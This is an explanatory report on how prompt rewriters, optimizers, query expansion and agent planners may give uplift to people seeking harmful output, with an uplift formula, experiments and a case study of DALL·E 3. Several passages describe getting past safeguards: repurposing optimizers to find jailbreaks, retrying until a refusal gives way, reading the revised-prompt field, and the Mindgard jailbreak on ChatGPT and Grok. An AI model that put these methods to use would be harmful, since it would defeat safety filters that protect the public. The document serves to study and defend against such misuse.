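# Prompt rewriters, query expanders and AI planners as a source of uplift for attackers

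## What rewriting components do and how uplift is measured

A rewriting component is any part of an AI system that changes or expands a request before the main model or tool acts on it. For example, someone types a few words into an image generator, search box or chatbot, and the system works from a longer or different text. Companies build these components because people often leave out details the model needs, and a fuller request usually gets a better result.

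A beginner who wants to cause harm may not know what to ask for, or may ask in a way that draws a refusal. A rewriting component that fixes weak requests could fix these too. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with the component than without it. It can be negative, because the component may remove the harmful part of a request or state it so plainly that the model refuses.

### Four kinds of component

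Rewriting components come in four main kinds, and one invented, harmless request can show how they differ: "Help me grow tomatoes on my balcony."

A prompt rewriter is a model that turns a user's prompt into a new one in a single pass, usually longer and more detailed. It might turn the tomato request into a paragraph asking for varieties that suit pots, a watering schedule and separate advice for sunny and shaded balconies. The rewritten prompt then goes to the target model, which produces the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, shows why the extra words help. It likens the model to a brilliant new employee who lacks context, and compares a bare request for an analytics dashboard with one that also asks for many features and a full implementation. The longer request adds no knowledge about dashboards and only makes it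 more explicit that the writer wants a good one.

Some rewriters also add details that the user didn't specify. OpenAI's developer documentation uses the example of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, although the original didn't make clear which animal wore it, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. By contrast, the instructions for OpenAI's sample research rewriter tell the model not to invent details the user hasn't given, and to mark those points as open-ended instead. For misuse, this is probably the most important difference among rewriters, because one that fills gaps may supply exactly the part a novice is missing, while one that only organizes a request adds little to what the novice already had.

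A prompt optimizer is a program that tries many versions of a prompt and uses their scores to keep improving it. Suppose a garden center runs a chatbot with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model ahead of any user's message. The developer collects a few dozen customer questions, including the tomato one, and marks which answers are good. The optimizer then tries different system prompts and keeps the one that scores best, without changing the tomato request. Google's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* works similarly, and the developer chooses the evaluation metrics and the target model.

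Product names don't reliably distinguish optimizers from rewriters. Google uses "prompt optimizer" for both this iterative tool and a fast one that improves a single prompt without scoring. The fast tool, which Google's *Zero-shot optimizer* illustrates with instructions for a chef teaching an apprentice, is a prompt rewriter. A true optimizer uses a score chosen by its operator, so the same loop can improve prompts for helpful gardening advice or for harmful output.

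Query expansion means adding terms, suggestions or extra searches to what a user typed into a search system. For the tomato request, a search engine might also look up dwarf varieties, container sizes and hours of sunlight. Google's *AI features and your website* calls its version "query fan-out". Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* describes a process in which a language model interprets the question and the system then sends out several related searches. Expansion can introduce people to terms they didn't know, so someone who has never heard the phrase "determinate variety" can end up reading about determinate varieties.

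A planner is the part of an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) that breaks a goal into tasks for the agent to carry out. It would turn the tomato request into tasks such as these: check the local climate, pick a variety, order pots and soil, and put watering reminders in a calendar. The other three kinds of component give the user text, pictures or links that the user still has to act on, while a planner can take over some of that work.

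### How common they are

Query expansion has the largest documented audience. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI Mode, the company's conversational search, has more than one billion monthly users. The article also gives a figure of over 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results. The Decoder reported the AI Mode figure alongside Google's results for the second quarter of 2026. Google says only that both features "may" use query expansion, so not all of these users' searches necessarily involve it.

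Image and video tools often rewrite prompts without anyone requesting it. OpenAI has the main model revise image prompts automatically. The rewriter in Google's video generator, Veo, adds details such as camera motions and sound effects. According to Google's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, it is on by default for Veo 2, and a developer who disables it may get worse videos. OpenAI returns the revised prompt to the developer's software, while Google returns Veo's only when the original prompt was shorter than 30 words. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the rewriter for DALL·E 3, which added detail and enforced content rules until Microsoft retired the model on March 4, 2026.

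Research tools also rewrite prompts. ChatGPT's deep research feature reads many web sources and writes a report. Before the reading starts, according to OpenAI, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions, and an intermediate model then combines the question and the replies into a more detailed prompt. Developers who call the research models directly get neither step unless they build it themselves.

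Planners have grown more elaborate. Anthropic began a beta test of "dynamic workflows" on October 9, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. These workflows let an agent handle a large job, such as reviewing hundreds of documents, by writing a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results.

Anthropic's *Prompt improver* describes a tool that rewrote developers' prompts on demand. It found the examples in a prompt, drafted a structured template, added detailed reasoning instructions and updated the examples to match. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it would close its programming interfaces for generating and improving prompts on August 17, together with the Workbench, the page where developers wrote and tested prompts. The playground that replaced the Workbench does not save prompt history or evaluate prompts, according to Anthropic's *How do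 I use the playground?*.

OpenAI has been cutting back too. Its *Prompt optimizer* covers a chat version, which rewrites a prompt according to current best practice, and a version that learns from a dataset of graded answers. OpenAI is withdrawing the dataset version, the only one that is a prompt optimizer in the strict sense, and scheduled the evaluation platform underneath it to shut down on November 30, 2026. Google was still documenting its zero-shot tool in October.

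Companies still use rewriting despite these closures, which mostly affect tools that developers opened on purpose and whose output they could inspect. The rewriting that remains is usually built into a product, where the user may not know about it. This kind of documentation shows that a feature exists but gives little information about how many people use it, so there is no good count outside search. Still, an ordinary person in late 2026, including one with a bad purpose, can hardly avoid rewriting components.

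### A formula for uplift

Let x be a request, R a component, M the target model and h a harm score. Suppose h runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for an answer that fully serves the harmful purpose. Uplift is then

U = E[h(M(R(x)))] − E[h(M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's answer to the request as typed, and M(R(x)) is its answer after the component has processed the request. E is the average over many runs, needed because the outputs of models and components vary from run to run. A positive U means the component helps the attacker.

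Veo's switch lets anyone run the same request with the rewriter on and off, which makes the comparison easy. Customers using DALL·E 3 on Microsoft's cloud could not turn the rewriter off, so they could not directly observe M(x).

Each average depends on the chance that the model answers (p) and the average usefulness of the answers it gives (q), which can move in opposite directions. Since a refusal scores zero, expected harm is p × q.

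In an invented example, a model without the component answers a harmful request 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and its answers are fairly useful (q = 0.6), so expected harm is 0.03. With the component, the model answers 30% of the time (p = 0.30), but the answers are less useful (q = 0.4) because the rewriting has blurred the request. Expected harm rises fourfold to 0.12, so U is 0.09, even though each answer is worse. Usefulness would have to fall to q = 0.1 to cancel the effect of the extra answers.

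A rewriter can also lower expected harm. If it makes the harmful purpose explicit, the few answers that get through might be excellent (q = 0.9), but the model might answer only 2% of the time. Expected harm would then drop from 0.03 to 0.018. Someone who looked only at answer quality would call the rewriter dangerous, even though it reduces expected harm.

The formula counts one attempt, and real attackers can try again. Suppose the attacker repeats the request until an answer comes and then stops, that the attempts are independent, and that nobody closes the account. The first example then develops like this:

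| | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer per attempt (p) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Usefulness of an answer (q) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm, 1 attempt | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Expected harm, up to 10 attempts | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Expected harm, up to 50 attempts | 0.55 | 0.40 |

With 22 or more attempts, the attacker does better without the component, because repeated attempts make up for a low p but not for a low q. If the provider notices repeated refusals and suspends the account, the attacker can't keep trying, and the single-attempt figures apply again. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the test allowed.

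### Who wants the harm

The formula assumes that the person who sends x wants the harmful result. This is true in only some of the cases that people call misuse of rewriting components. Four different situations are easy to confuse here.

In the simplest case, a novice enters a harmful, badly worded request into a product with a built-in rewriting component. The formula applies unchanged, and the baseline is what the novice would have typed and received without the component.

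A skilled person can instead repurpose an optimizer, a loop designed to find prompts that produce good answers, by changing its score to reward forbidden ones. The loop then searches for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Uplift here should be measured against the same expert working by hand, so the gain is likely to be more in speed and volume than in knowledge. Closing a commercial optimizer would hardly hinder someone who can write the loop themselves. Security staff run the same kind of search in red teaming, where they attack a system to find its faults.

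Sometimes the person running the optimizer is the victim. An outsider tampers with the feedback that the optimizer learns from, and the garden center's chatbot ends up with instructions its owner would never have written. The customers' requests are still harmless. Measuring the damage requires comparing the corrupted component, R′, with the clean one, R, on those requests: E[h(M(R′(x)))] − E[h(M(R(x)))]. Comparing R′ with no component would mix the attacker's contribution with the effect the optimizer would have had without the tampering.

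Finally, a component may add harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's otter acquired a heartwarming style that wasn't in the request, and a rewriter can insert a nastier detail in the same way. The formula will return a positive number, but no person is trying to do harm, so this is a product defect and not uplift in the sense defined above. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a filter that blocks harmful requests may well stop the novice but will do nothing when the original request was innocent.

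### What test scores leave out

Researchers rarely measure harm directly. In published tests, they most often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The ASR is close to p, but it doesn't reflect how good the answers are. In the first invented example, the ASR rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%, while expected harm rises only fourfold.

To estimate q, researchers often use a judge model, which scores how harmful or useful another model's answer is. The judge reads the instructions but does not try them out, so an answer with a plausible but wrong step can score as well as a correct one. Rewriting may make this worse. Anthropic noted that its improver's templates led to longer and more thorough responses. If a judge favors length and tidy structure, its scores would show uplift even where the substance had not changed. A reasonable check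 is to have human experts grade a sample without telling them which answers came through the component.

Optimizers also make results harder to trust, because the judge that measures success may be the one whose scores the optimizer was trying to raise. OpenAI warns customers that results depend on the quality of their graders, and an attacker's loop has the same weakness. If the judge overrates confident nonsense, the loop will find prompts that produce it, and the reported ASR will be high. A result is more believable when the final scores come from a different judge than the one that guided the search.

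Even an answer with a perfect score may not lead to harm, because someone with good instructions may still need materials, money, practice and the nerve to go ahead, and may get caught. The 0.12 in the example is on a scale for scoring answers, so it does not mean a 12% chance that somebody gets hurt.

Then there is the question of what the person could have found anyway. The formula's baseline is the same model without the component, but nobody is limited to that. They can reword the request themselves, try another model, or search the web. Let b be the score they could reach by ordinary search, and assume they use whichever route is better. The component is then worth

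max(E[h(M(R(x)))], b) − max(E[h(M(x))], b)

With the figures from the first example and b = 0.10, this comes to 0.02, much less than the 0.09 from the laboratory comparison. If b is 0.15, it is zero, because search is already the better route.

This correction is easy to overdo, because b should reflect what the person in question would find. An impatient beginner would not find in an evening what a determined expert could find in a week. Ordinary search is also no longer a clean baseline. If the search engine expands a question into several others, the supposedly unaided person is already using a rewriting component, so a study of query expansion has to compare it with a search engine that has the feature switched off. For planners, search is a poor comparison because search results can explain a procedure but not carry it out. A fairer test gives the same person ordinary tools and the same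 goal, and records how far they get and how long it takes.

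## Does automatic rewriting help people get what they want? Two experiments with 3,750 participants

Harmless tasks are the easiest way to test whether rewriters give people more of what they want, because the model rarely refuses and researchers can publish everything. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with 3,750 participants. They preregistered both, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

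### Copying a picture and designing a logo

In the first experiment, in December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to copy one of 15 randomly assigned target images as closely as possible. In the second, in mid-2025, 1,857 people each designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs, also assigned at random. One brief, for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, required a pine tree, hops and barley and left the rest open.

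The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of three image generators, without saying which. The DALL·E 2 group used OpenAI's older model. The "mostly unchanged" group used DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt as written. The rewriting group used DALL·E 3 with its default behavior, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail, before it reached the image model. Participants saw the picture but not the rewritten text. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. The generators kept no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to be complete on its own.

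The researchers scored the copies using CLIP, a neural network that represents each picture as a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity between the lists for the copy and the target, and it approaches 1 as the pictures become more alike. Since the same prompt produces a different picture each time, they generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged the scores. DreamSim, a measure built to match human perception more closely, gave consistent results.

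The logos had no target to match. Instead, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, looked at pairs of logos and picked the one that better met the brief. It made nearly 21 million of these comparisons, and a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned them into a strength β for each logo:

Pr(logo i beats logo j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A logo with a β 0.8 higher than its rival's should win about 69% of the time. Jahani and colleagues tried to check these scores against human ratings of about 19,000 pairs, but the raters disagreed too much for the check to be of much use. The logo results therefore depend heavily on one model's judgments.

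### Separating the model from the user

People using DALL·E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL·E 2, without being told to. They also got better pictures, which could have come from the better model, the longer prompts or both. To separate the two effects, the researchers sent the prompts written for DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3, and those written for DALL·E 3 to DALL·E 2.

Let Q(m, P) be the average quality when model m receives the set of prompts P, with P₂ written by DALL·E 2 users and P₃ by DALL·E 3 users in the mostly unchanged group. The total gain then splits into two parts:

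Q(3, P₃) − Q(2, P₂) = [Q(3, P₂) − Q(2, P₂)] + [Q(3, P₃) − Q(3, P₂)]

The left bracket is the model's contribution, measured by changing the model while keeping the prompts fixed, and the right bracket is the users' contribution, measured by changing the prompts on the same model. In the copying task, the two contributions were about equal. DALL·E 2's copies were not detectably better with P₃ than with P₂, so the longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra detail.

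In the logo task, the model accounted for about 93% of the gain. Users' changes to their prompts accounted for about 7%, too small a share to distinguish from zero. This limits how much a rewriter could have contributed.

### The effect of hidden rewriting

| | Copying an image (similarity) | Designing a logo (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over DALL·E 2, prompts mostly unchanged | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Gain over DALL·E 2, with hidden rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |
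| Change in the gain due to rewriting | −58% | +3.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −76% to −40% | −5.6% to +12.1% |

In the copying task, rewriting removed more than half the benefit of the better model. In the logo task, the estimated effect is slightly positive, but the interval runs from a small loss to a modest benefit (p = 0.44). According to the paper's abstract, rewriting can "modestly improve performance" when it fits the task, which is a stronger claim than the logo result supports.

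Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts from the copying task and found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't fit the target image. This is unsurprising, because the user could see that image but GPT-4 never received it. If the picture shows a woman with a shopping basket, for example, any background GPT-4 adds behind her is a guess and will usually be wrong.

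Participants might also have struggled to learn from pictures made with text they hadn't written, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the rewriting group was already behind the mostly unchanged group on the first attempt, before anyone had seen a result. Further attempts didn't close the gap. The rewriting group's best copies were better than the best from DALL·E 2 but worse than the mostly unchanged group's best.

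Jahani and colleagues report in their appendix that GPT-4 still modified 59% of the prompts in the mostly unchanged group. OpenAI offered no way to turn the rewriter off, and the hidden instruction worked only in part. On a text-similarity scale where 100 is an exact match, the final prompts averaged 77 in that group and 44 in the rewriting group. The experiments therefore compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting rather than with no rewriting. If the light edits also made the copies worse, the true loss from rewriting is larger than 58%. In the logo task, the same problem could hide a real effect in either direction.

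The logo groups also differed a little in experience. About 7% of the rewriting group had never used GPT tools, compared with 11% of the mostly unchanged group. One imbalance of this size is unsurprising among 18 such checks across the two experiments, but it's another reason not to rely on a 3.2% difference. The researchers treat the rewriting group as a secondary, diagnostic part of the study.

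### Did beginners gain more?

The worry about misuse is that rewriting helps people who can't write a good prompt themselves, so the most useful breakdown of the results would be by skill. The paper's main analysis of this kind leaves out the rewriting group and covers the upgrade from DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3, which helped most at the lower end of the results.

The appendix has mixed evidence on that group. After adjusting for the difficulty of each image, copying scores varied more in the rewriting group than in either of the others. Without the adjustment, the differences in spread weren't statistically significant. Compared with DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with rewriting seemed to improve weak results most on one measure and strong results most on another.

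These analyses also rank the results people got rather than sorting people by a skill measured beforehand. Self-reported experience would be a poor substitute for that measure, because frequent programmers and heavier users of generative AI did worse on average across the copying experiment. So the experiments don't provide good evidence on whether hidden rewriting favors beginners.

### Rewriting for text models

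Studies of text models are more favorable to rewriting. In an early example, *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023), Cheng, Liu and colleagues started with about 14,000 prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a worse one. ChatGPT compared the two answers and revised the prompt to ask for what made the preferred answer better. The team then trained a small model, based on Llama 2, on the original and revised prompts. Despite its name, the finished system (BPO) is a single-pass prompt rewriter.

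With GPT-4 as the judge, answers to the rewritten prompts won more often than they lost, by a margin of 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for Claude 2. Cheng and colleagues saw the largest gains on a set of 80 varied questions and concluded that rewriting helps most with open-ended requests. Claude 2's results fit this conclusion well, with a margin of 20 points on that set and 2 on another, but GPT-4's margins were 6 points on the first and 28 on the second. They also note that rewriting made answers to open-ended questions more comprehensive. A judge model may score such answers too highly.

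*Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used five benchmarks with fixed answers, including science questions and grade-school math, so the results didn't depend on a judge's preferences. Across four small open models, BPO raised average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, and the team's own single-pass rewriter, MePO, raised it by about 5 to 8. The team trained MePO to write clear, precise prompts that kept all the original information and added only brief cues for reasoning. Long, instruction-heavy prompts from large models could overwhelm small ones and lead to wrong answers.

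*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on messier prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations in which the user had shown dissatisfaction. A model rewrote the prompt that had led to the bad answer, and a chatbot then answered the rewritten prompt. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and chatbot, a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answer about 80% of the time and the old one 19% of the time.

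That 80% probably overstates the effect of rewriting, because the old answers came from the conversation logs and GPT-4o wrote the new ones. When the much smaller Llama 3 8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new answers lost 63% of the comparisons. When GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, the new answers won 59%. A test of rewriting alone would also need GPT-4o's answers to the original prompts, which are M(x) in the uplift formula.

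Most models' rewrites did better later in a conversation. With GPT-4o mini, the new answer won 68% of the time in conversations of fewer than five turns and 81% in longer ones. A longer conversation gives the rewriter more information about what the user wants, although the logged answers may also have been worse there.

Another way to get this information is to ask the user. In *PromptPilot*, Gutheil, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave half of 80 participants an assistant that pointed out gaps in their prompts, asked questions and left the final wording to them. On three work-related writing tasks, the median score was 78.3 with the assistant and 61.7 without it (p = 0.045). But *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), a comparison across three language-model systems, found that prompts improved with a checklist scored best and usually needed only one turn, while clarifying questions helped less consistently.

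### From harmless goals to harmful ones

The simplest reading of the image experiments is that rewriting may help a little when the goal is loose and hurts when it is exact. The math results don't quite fit, because a math problem has one right answer and rewriting still helped. This may be because the prompt contains the whole math problem, whereas the user could see the target image and the rewriter couldn't. A rewriter probably does the most damage when it has to guess something that only the user knows. This is an inference from a few studies, and the two image tasks also used different scoring methods and were 18 months apart.

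If the pattern carries over to misuse, added detail might help someone with a loose goal, such as making any picture that demeans a group, but someone who needs a convincing fake of a particular document might do better without the rewriter. Neither experiment tested this, because all the tasks were harmless.

The image experiments also provide almost no evidence about refusals. When Jahani and colleagues regenerated the images, they dropped prompts that repeatedly set off OpenAI's safety filter, which removed 343 prompts from the copying experiment. In the uplift formula's terms, they measured usefulness (q) while the chance of an answer (p) was close to 1. For harmful requests, p wouldn't be close to 1, especially with a rewriter like DALL·E 3's that also enforces content rules.

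The closest evidence comes from the chatbot study, in which human reviewers compared 100 rewrites with the original prompts. About three quarters clearly kept the user's intent. Most of the rest were writing requests, mainly explicit or inappropriate ones, which the rewriter had made more acceptable, often changing their purpose completely. Sarkar and colleagues found no rewrite that helped a jailbreak, but their sample came from conversations already screened for toxicity. They warn that a rewriter could let a jailbreak attempt through.

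## DALL·E 3: a rewriter that adds detail and enforces rules

The rewriter that made people's copies worse in the image experiments also served as a safety measure. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which sets out the model's risks and safeguards, describes how ChatGPT added detail to vague requests to get a more interesting picture and, in the same step, removed things the rules didn't allow, such as the names of public figures.

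### From request to picture

A request had to pass several checks. ChatGPT refused some topics, classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories) looked for messages that broke the usage policy, and blocklists caught particular terms. ChatGPT rewrote the requests that passed and sent the new text to the image model. A final set of classifiers checked the finished image and could block it before the user saw it.

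In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) followed some harmless prompts through this system. ChatGPT turned a one-line request for a posh pelican with a monocle at the Monaco Grand Prix into four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolor and a vector image. It added a railing for the pelican to perch on and yachts in the harbor.

Willison also reproduced ChatGPT's hidden instructions for writing DALL·E 3 prompts. ChatGPT had to name the type of image in every prompt and make at least one or two of every four images photos unless the request suggested otherwise. It also had to "silently modify" any description that named or hinted at a celebrity, even if the user had asked it to leave the prompt alone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became one for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey.

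In the uplift formula, this kind of rewriting raises the chance of an answer (p) and lowers its usefulness (q). The user gets a picture instead of a refusal, but it doesn't show the person they asked for, so it is nearly worthless to someone who wanted a fake of a real person. This fails if the image model draws the real person anyway. The early version sometimes produced recognizable public figures from prompts that named nobody, perhaps because the rest of the description still fit them. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier that checked the finished picture for public figures.

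The instructions treated artists differently. If a user asked for the style of a recent artist, ChatGPT was to say that it couldn't refer to that artist, and then replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. The rewriter was thus using permitted words to get nearly the same picture. That may be a reasonable compromise for copyright, but a rewriter that did the same for a dangerous request would provide uplift.

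OpenAI's red teamers found that DALL·E 3 could make realistic pictures of events that never happened, and that the choice of style affected how believable they were. The rule about photos could therefore also have helped someone who wanted a misleading picture but didn't think to ask for a photo, since they might have received one anyway. This is a guess from the instructions, and OpenAI didn't test it.

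### How well the rules worked

OpenAI tested its public-figure rules on two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set, which asked for public figures outright. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version of DALL·E 3 and in none from the launch version.

The second set came from a trial with early users. OpenAI picked prompts that it had already found likely to produce public figures, although they tended to ask for them less openly. The launch version gave these results:

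| Outcome | Share of the 500 prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Picture with a public figure | 0.7% |

A failure rate of 0.7%, or three or four prompts in 500, is low, but we can't tell how much the rewriter contributed to it. OpenAI had strengthened several safeguards at once, and it published no results with the rewriter switched off. The rewriter's successes would all be among the 36.5% of prompts that produced images without a famous face, but some of those prompts may have avoided one by chance. A later check blocked another 29.0% after they had been through ChatGPT, which suggests that a good deal got past the rewriter, although some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

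A second test isolates the rewriting better, though it concerned diversity rather than harmful content. By default, DALL·E 3 mostly drew people who looked white, young and female. OpenAI therefore had ChatGPT add details such as gender and ethnicity when a prompt didn't specify them, and scored how closely the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. It tried two versions of ChatGPT's instructions, each with and without a second model that rewrote the prompt again.

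| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Specially trained GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Tuning the instructions added 3.2 points, and the best second rewriter added another 13.1. OpenAI launched the system with only the tuned instructions, which scored 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience.

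OpenAI knew how to make its rewriter follow the rules more closely but chose a faster, simpler system. A company that uses a rewriter to enforce rules on harmful content would face the same choice, because each extra pass makes the user wait longer. The smaller, specially trained model did slightly better than GPT-4 when combined with the tuned instructions, so the extra pass doesn't need a very large model.

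### People and traits nobody asked for

OpenAI uses "grounding" to mean specifying in a prompt what should be in the picture, and "over-grounding" to mean that the rewriter specifies too much. In one example, ChatGPT's rewritten prompt described a palace built of golden potatoes with tiny potato kings outside, and placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the blurred scenery behind him.

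These mistakes show how a rewriter can change a picture in ways that the user didn't choose and may not be able to trace. Removing content causes a similar problem. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether image models refuse too many harmless requests, describes rewriters that replaced sensitive words with neutral ones and often changed the meaning of the prompt.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image system with a rewriter that both interprets vague prompts and removes unsafe content, takes a more optimistic view. Its argument is that a rewriter can always return the prompt unchanged, so a well-designed one "can only help and never hurt". In symbols, if q is the quality of the picture,

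max over R of E[q(M(R(x)))] ≥ E[q(M(x))]

This is true because R can leave x unchanged. But the inequality describes the best possible rewriter, which changes x only when that helps. A real rewriter can make the wrong choice, as it did with the potato citizens, and the losses in the copying experiment show that such choices can do more harm than good overall.

### Mandatory rewriting on Azure

Microsoft also sold DALL·E 3 to developers through its cloud service, Azure, where rewriting was compulsory. Azure returned the rewritten prompt in a field called revised_prompt. In Microsoft's example, rewriting expanded the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" to about 85 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Microsoft's documentation also shows the Seattle picture with and without rewriting.

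A developer who received an offensive picture could check the visible field to see whether the offensive part was already in the rewritten prompt. An attacker could use the same field to see what the rewriter had removed. One check wouldn't tell either of them much, since the same request could produce different text each time.

Microsoft lists rewriting as the first step and content filtering as the second. If the filter checked only the rewritten text, and the rewriter had already removed the prohibited content, the filter would have nothing to block and might not record the attempt. Any provider that suspends accounts after repeated violations would therefore want to keep the original request as well.

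### When the request was harmless

If a harmless request produces a harmful picture, the rewriter may have written the harm into the prompt, or the image model may have added it to a prompt that was still harmless. Both can also contribute. For example, a rewriter might add a woman to a scene that had no people in it, and an image model that tends to sexualize women might then draw her in a sexualized way.

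Both halves of that example appear in OpenAI's system card. The rewriter sometimes added people, and the early image model occasionally made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women. When a classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI sent the prompt back to the image model with a setting that steered it away from such content. The rate fell to 0.7% on prompts designed to provoke the problem (unrelated to the 0.7% for public figures), but OpenAI gave no starting rate. Because the fix changed how the image model drew the picture, the image model was probably responsible for at least part of the problem.

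The best-known complaint about this kind of harm came from Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who had spent three months testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator based on DALL·E 3. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) told a committee of Microsoft's board that the product could add sexualized women to pictures when the prompt was innocent. One image produced from the prompt "car accident" showed a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. Jones sent the committee more than 200 troubling images and wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission the same day. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards.

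The letters include some of the prompts that Jones typed and descriptions of the pictures, but no rewritten prompts, so readers can't tell whether a rewriter or the image model added the woman to the scene. In an interview for *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024), Jones called the image model, DALL·E, the "core issue", but added that people using ChatGPT wouldn't get the same harmful pictures because OpenAI and Microsoft had put different safeguards around it. If so, the problem may have come from the image model and been worse in one product because of its safeguards, which could have included rewriting, filters or both. Microsoft told O'Brien that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels.

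The 2025 reports about Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, are harder to interpret because the users had also selected a preset called Spicy. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) lists it as one of four presets for turning a picture into a video, along with Custom, Normal and Fun. With Spicy selected, journalists at several outlets typed ordinary descriptions of celebrities and got videos of them undressed or partly undressed, although the tool sometimes blocked the result. In Gizmodo's tests, women ended up topless or nude far more often than men, even when the prompts were otherwise identical.

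Choosing a preset called Spicy is itself a request, even if the typed words are innocent. The preset might add words to the prompt, which would make it a rewriter, or it might change the video model's settings or relax a filter. The published tests can't show which. The comparison of men and women shows that the typed words didn't cause the difference, but either a rewriter or the video model could have treated the two groups differently.

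In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a prompt that led ChatGPT to produce graphic sexual and violent images. The researchers had slightly altered a popular prompt that people used for jokes, according to the BBC report carried in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers claimed that small changes could still get around them (TechCentral.ie, *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, 2026).

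In July Mindgard found that the technique also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content. When Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Grok's pictures looked more stylized than ChatGPT's, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, thought differences in training material might be the reason.

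The prompt left the content open, so some part of each system must have supplied it. In ChatGPT that could have been the language model that writes the image prompt, the image model, or both. The news reports don't include the revised prompts, so they don't show which it was. The prompt worked on two companies' products, so a fault in one rewriter is less likely to be the whole explanation. Unlike Jones with "car accident", Mindgard's researchers were trying to get forbidden pictures, so this was a jailbreak despite its innocent wording.

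Image models can produce unsafe pictures from safe-looking prompts even without a rewriter. *ART* (2024) presents an automated red-teaming system that writes and tests such prompts. They often produced unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion, an open model that people can run without a rewriter. A few of the same prompts produced nudity, blood and violence on DALL·E 3, although those pictures were less extreme. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) calls such prompts "implicitly adversarial" and warns that they disproportionately affect users from underrepresented communities.

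Results from a rewriter built for attack are much better evidence of uplift than any of these complaints. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) reports that prompts from such a rewriter raised DALL·E 3's chance of producing an explicit image from zero to over 50%. But the researchers had trained the rewriter to evade detection, so the result doesn't mean the rewriter inside a commercial image generator would have the same effect.

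### How image products handle rewriting now

OpenAI still rewrites image prompts, but developers can now avoid this. They can send a prompt straight to the image model or have a main model, such as GPT-6 Astra, call it for them, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*. OpenAI documents automatic prompt revision for the second route. Sending the same prompts by both routes would give a rough estimate of the rewriter's effect, as long as the two routes apply similar safety checks.

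It is less clear whether Grok rewrites prompts. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated in November 2026, doesn't mention rewriting. Documentation from fal, which resells access to Grok Imagine, shows a revised_prompt field in the model's output, but the field is empty in the example. That could mean that nothing rewrote the prompt, or that xAI doesn't disclose the new text.

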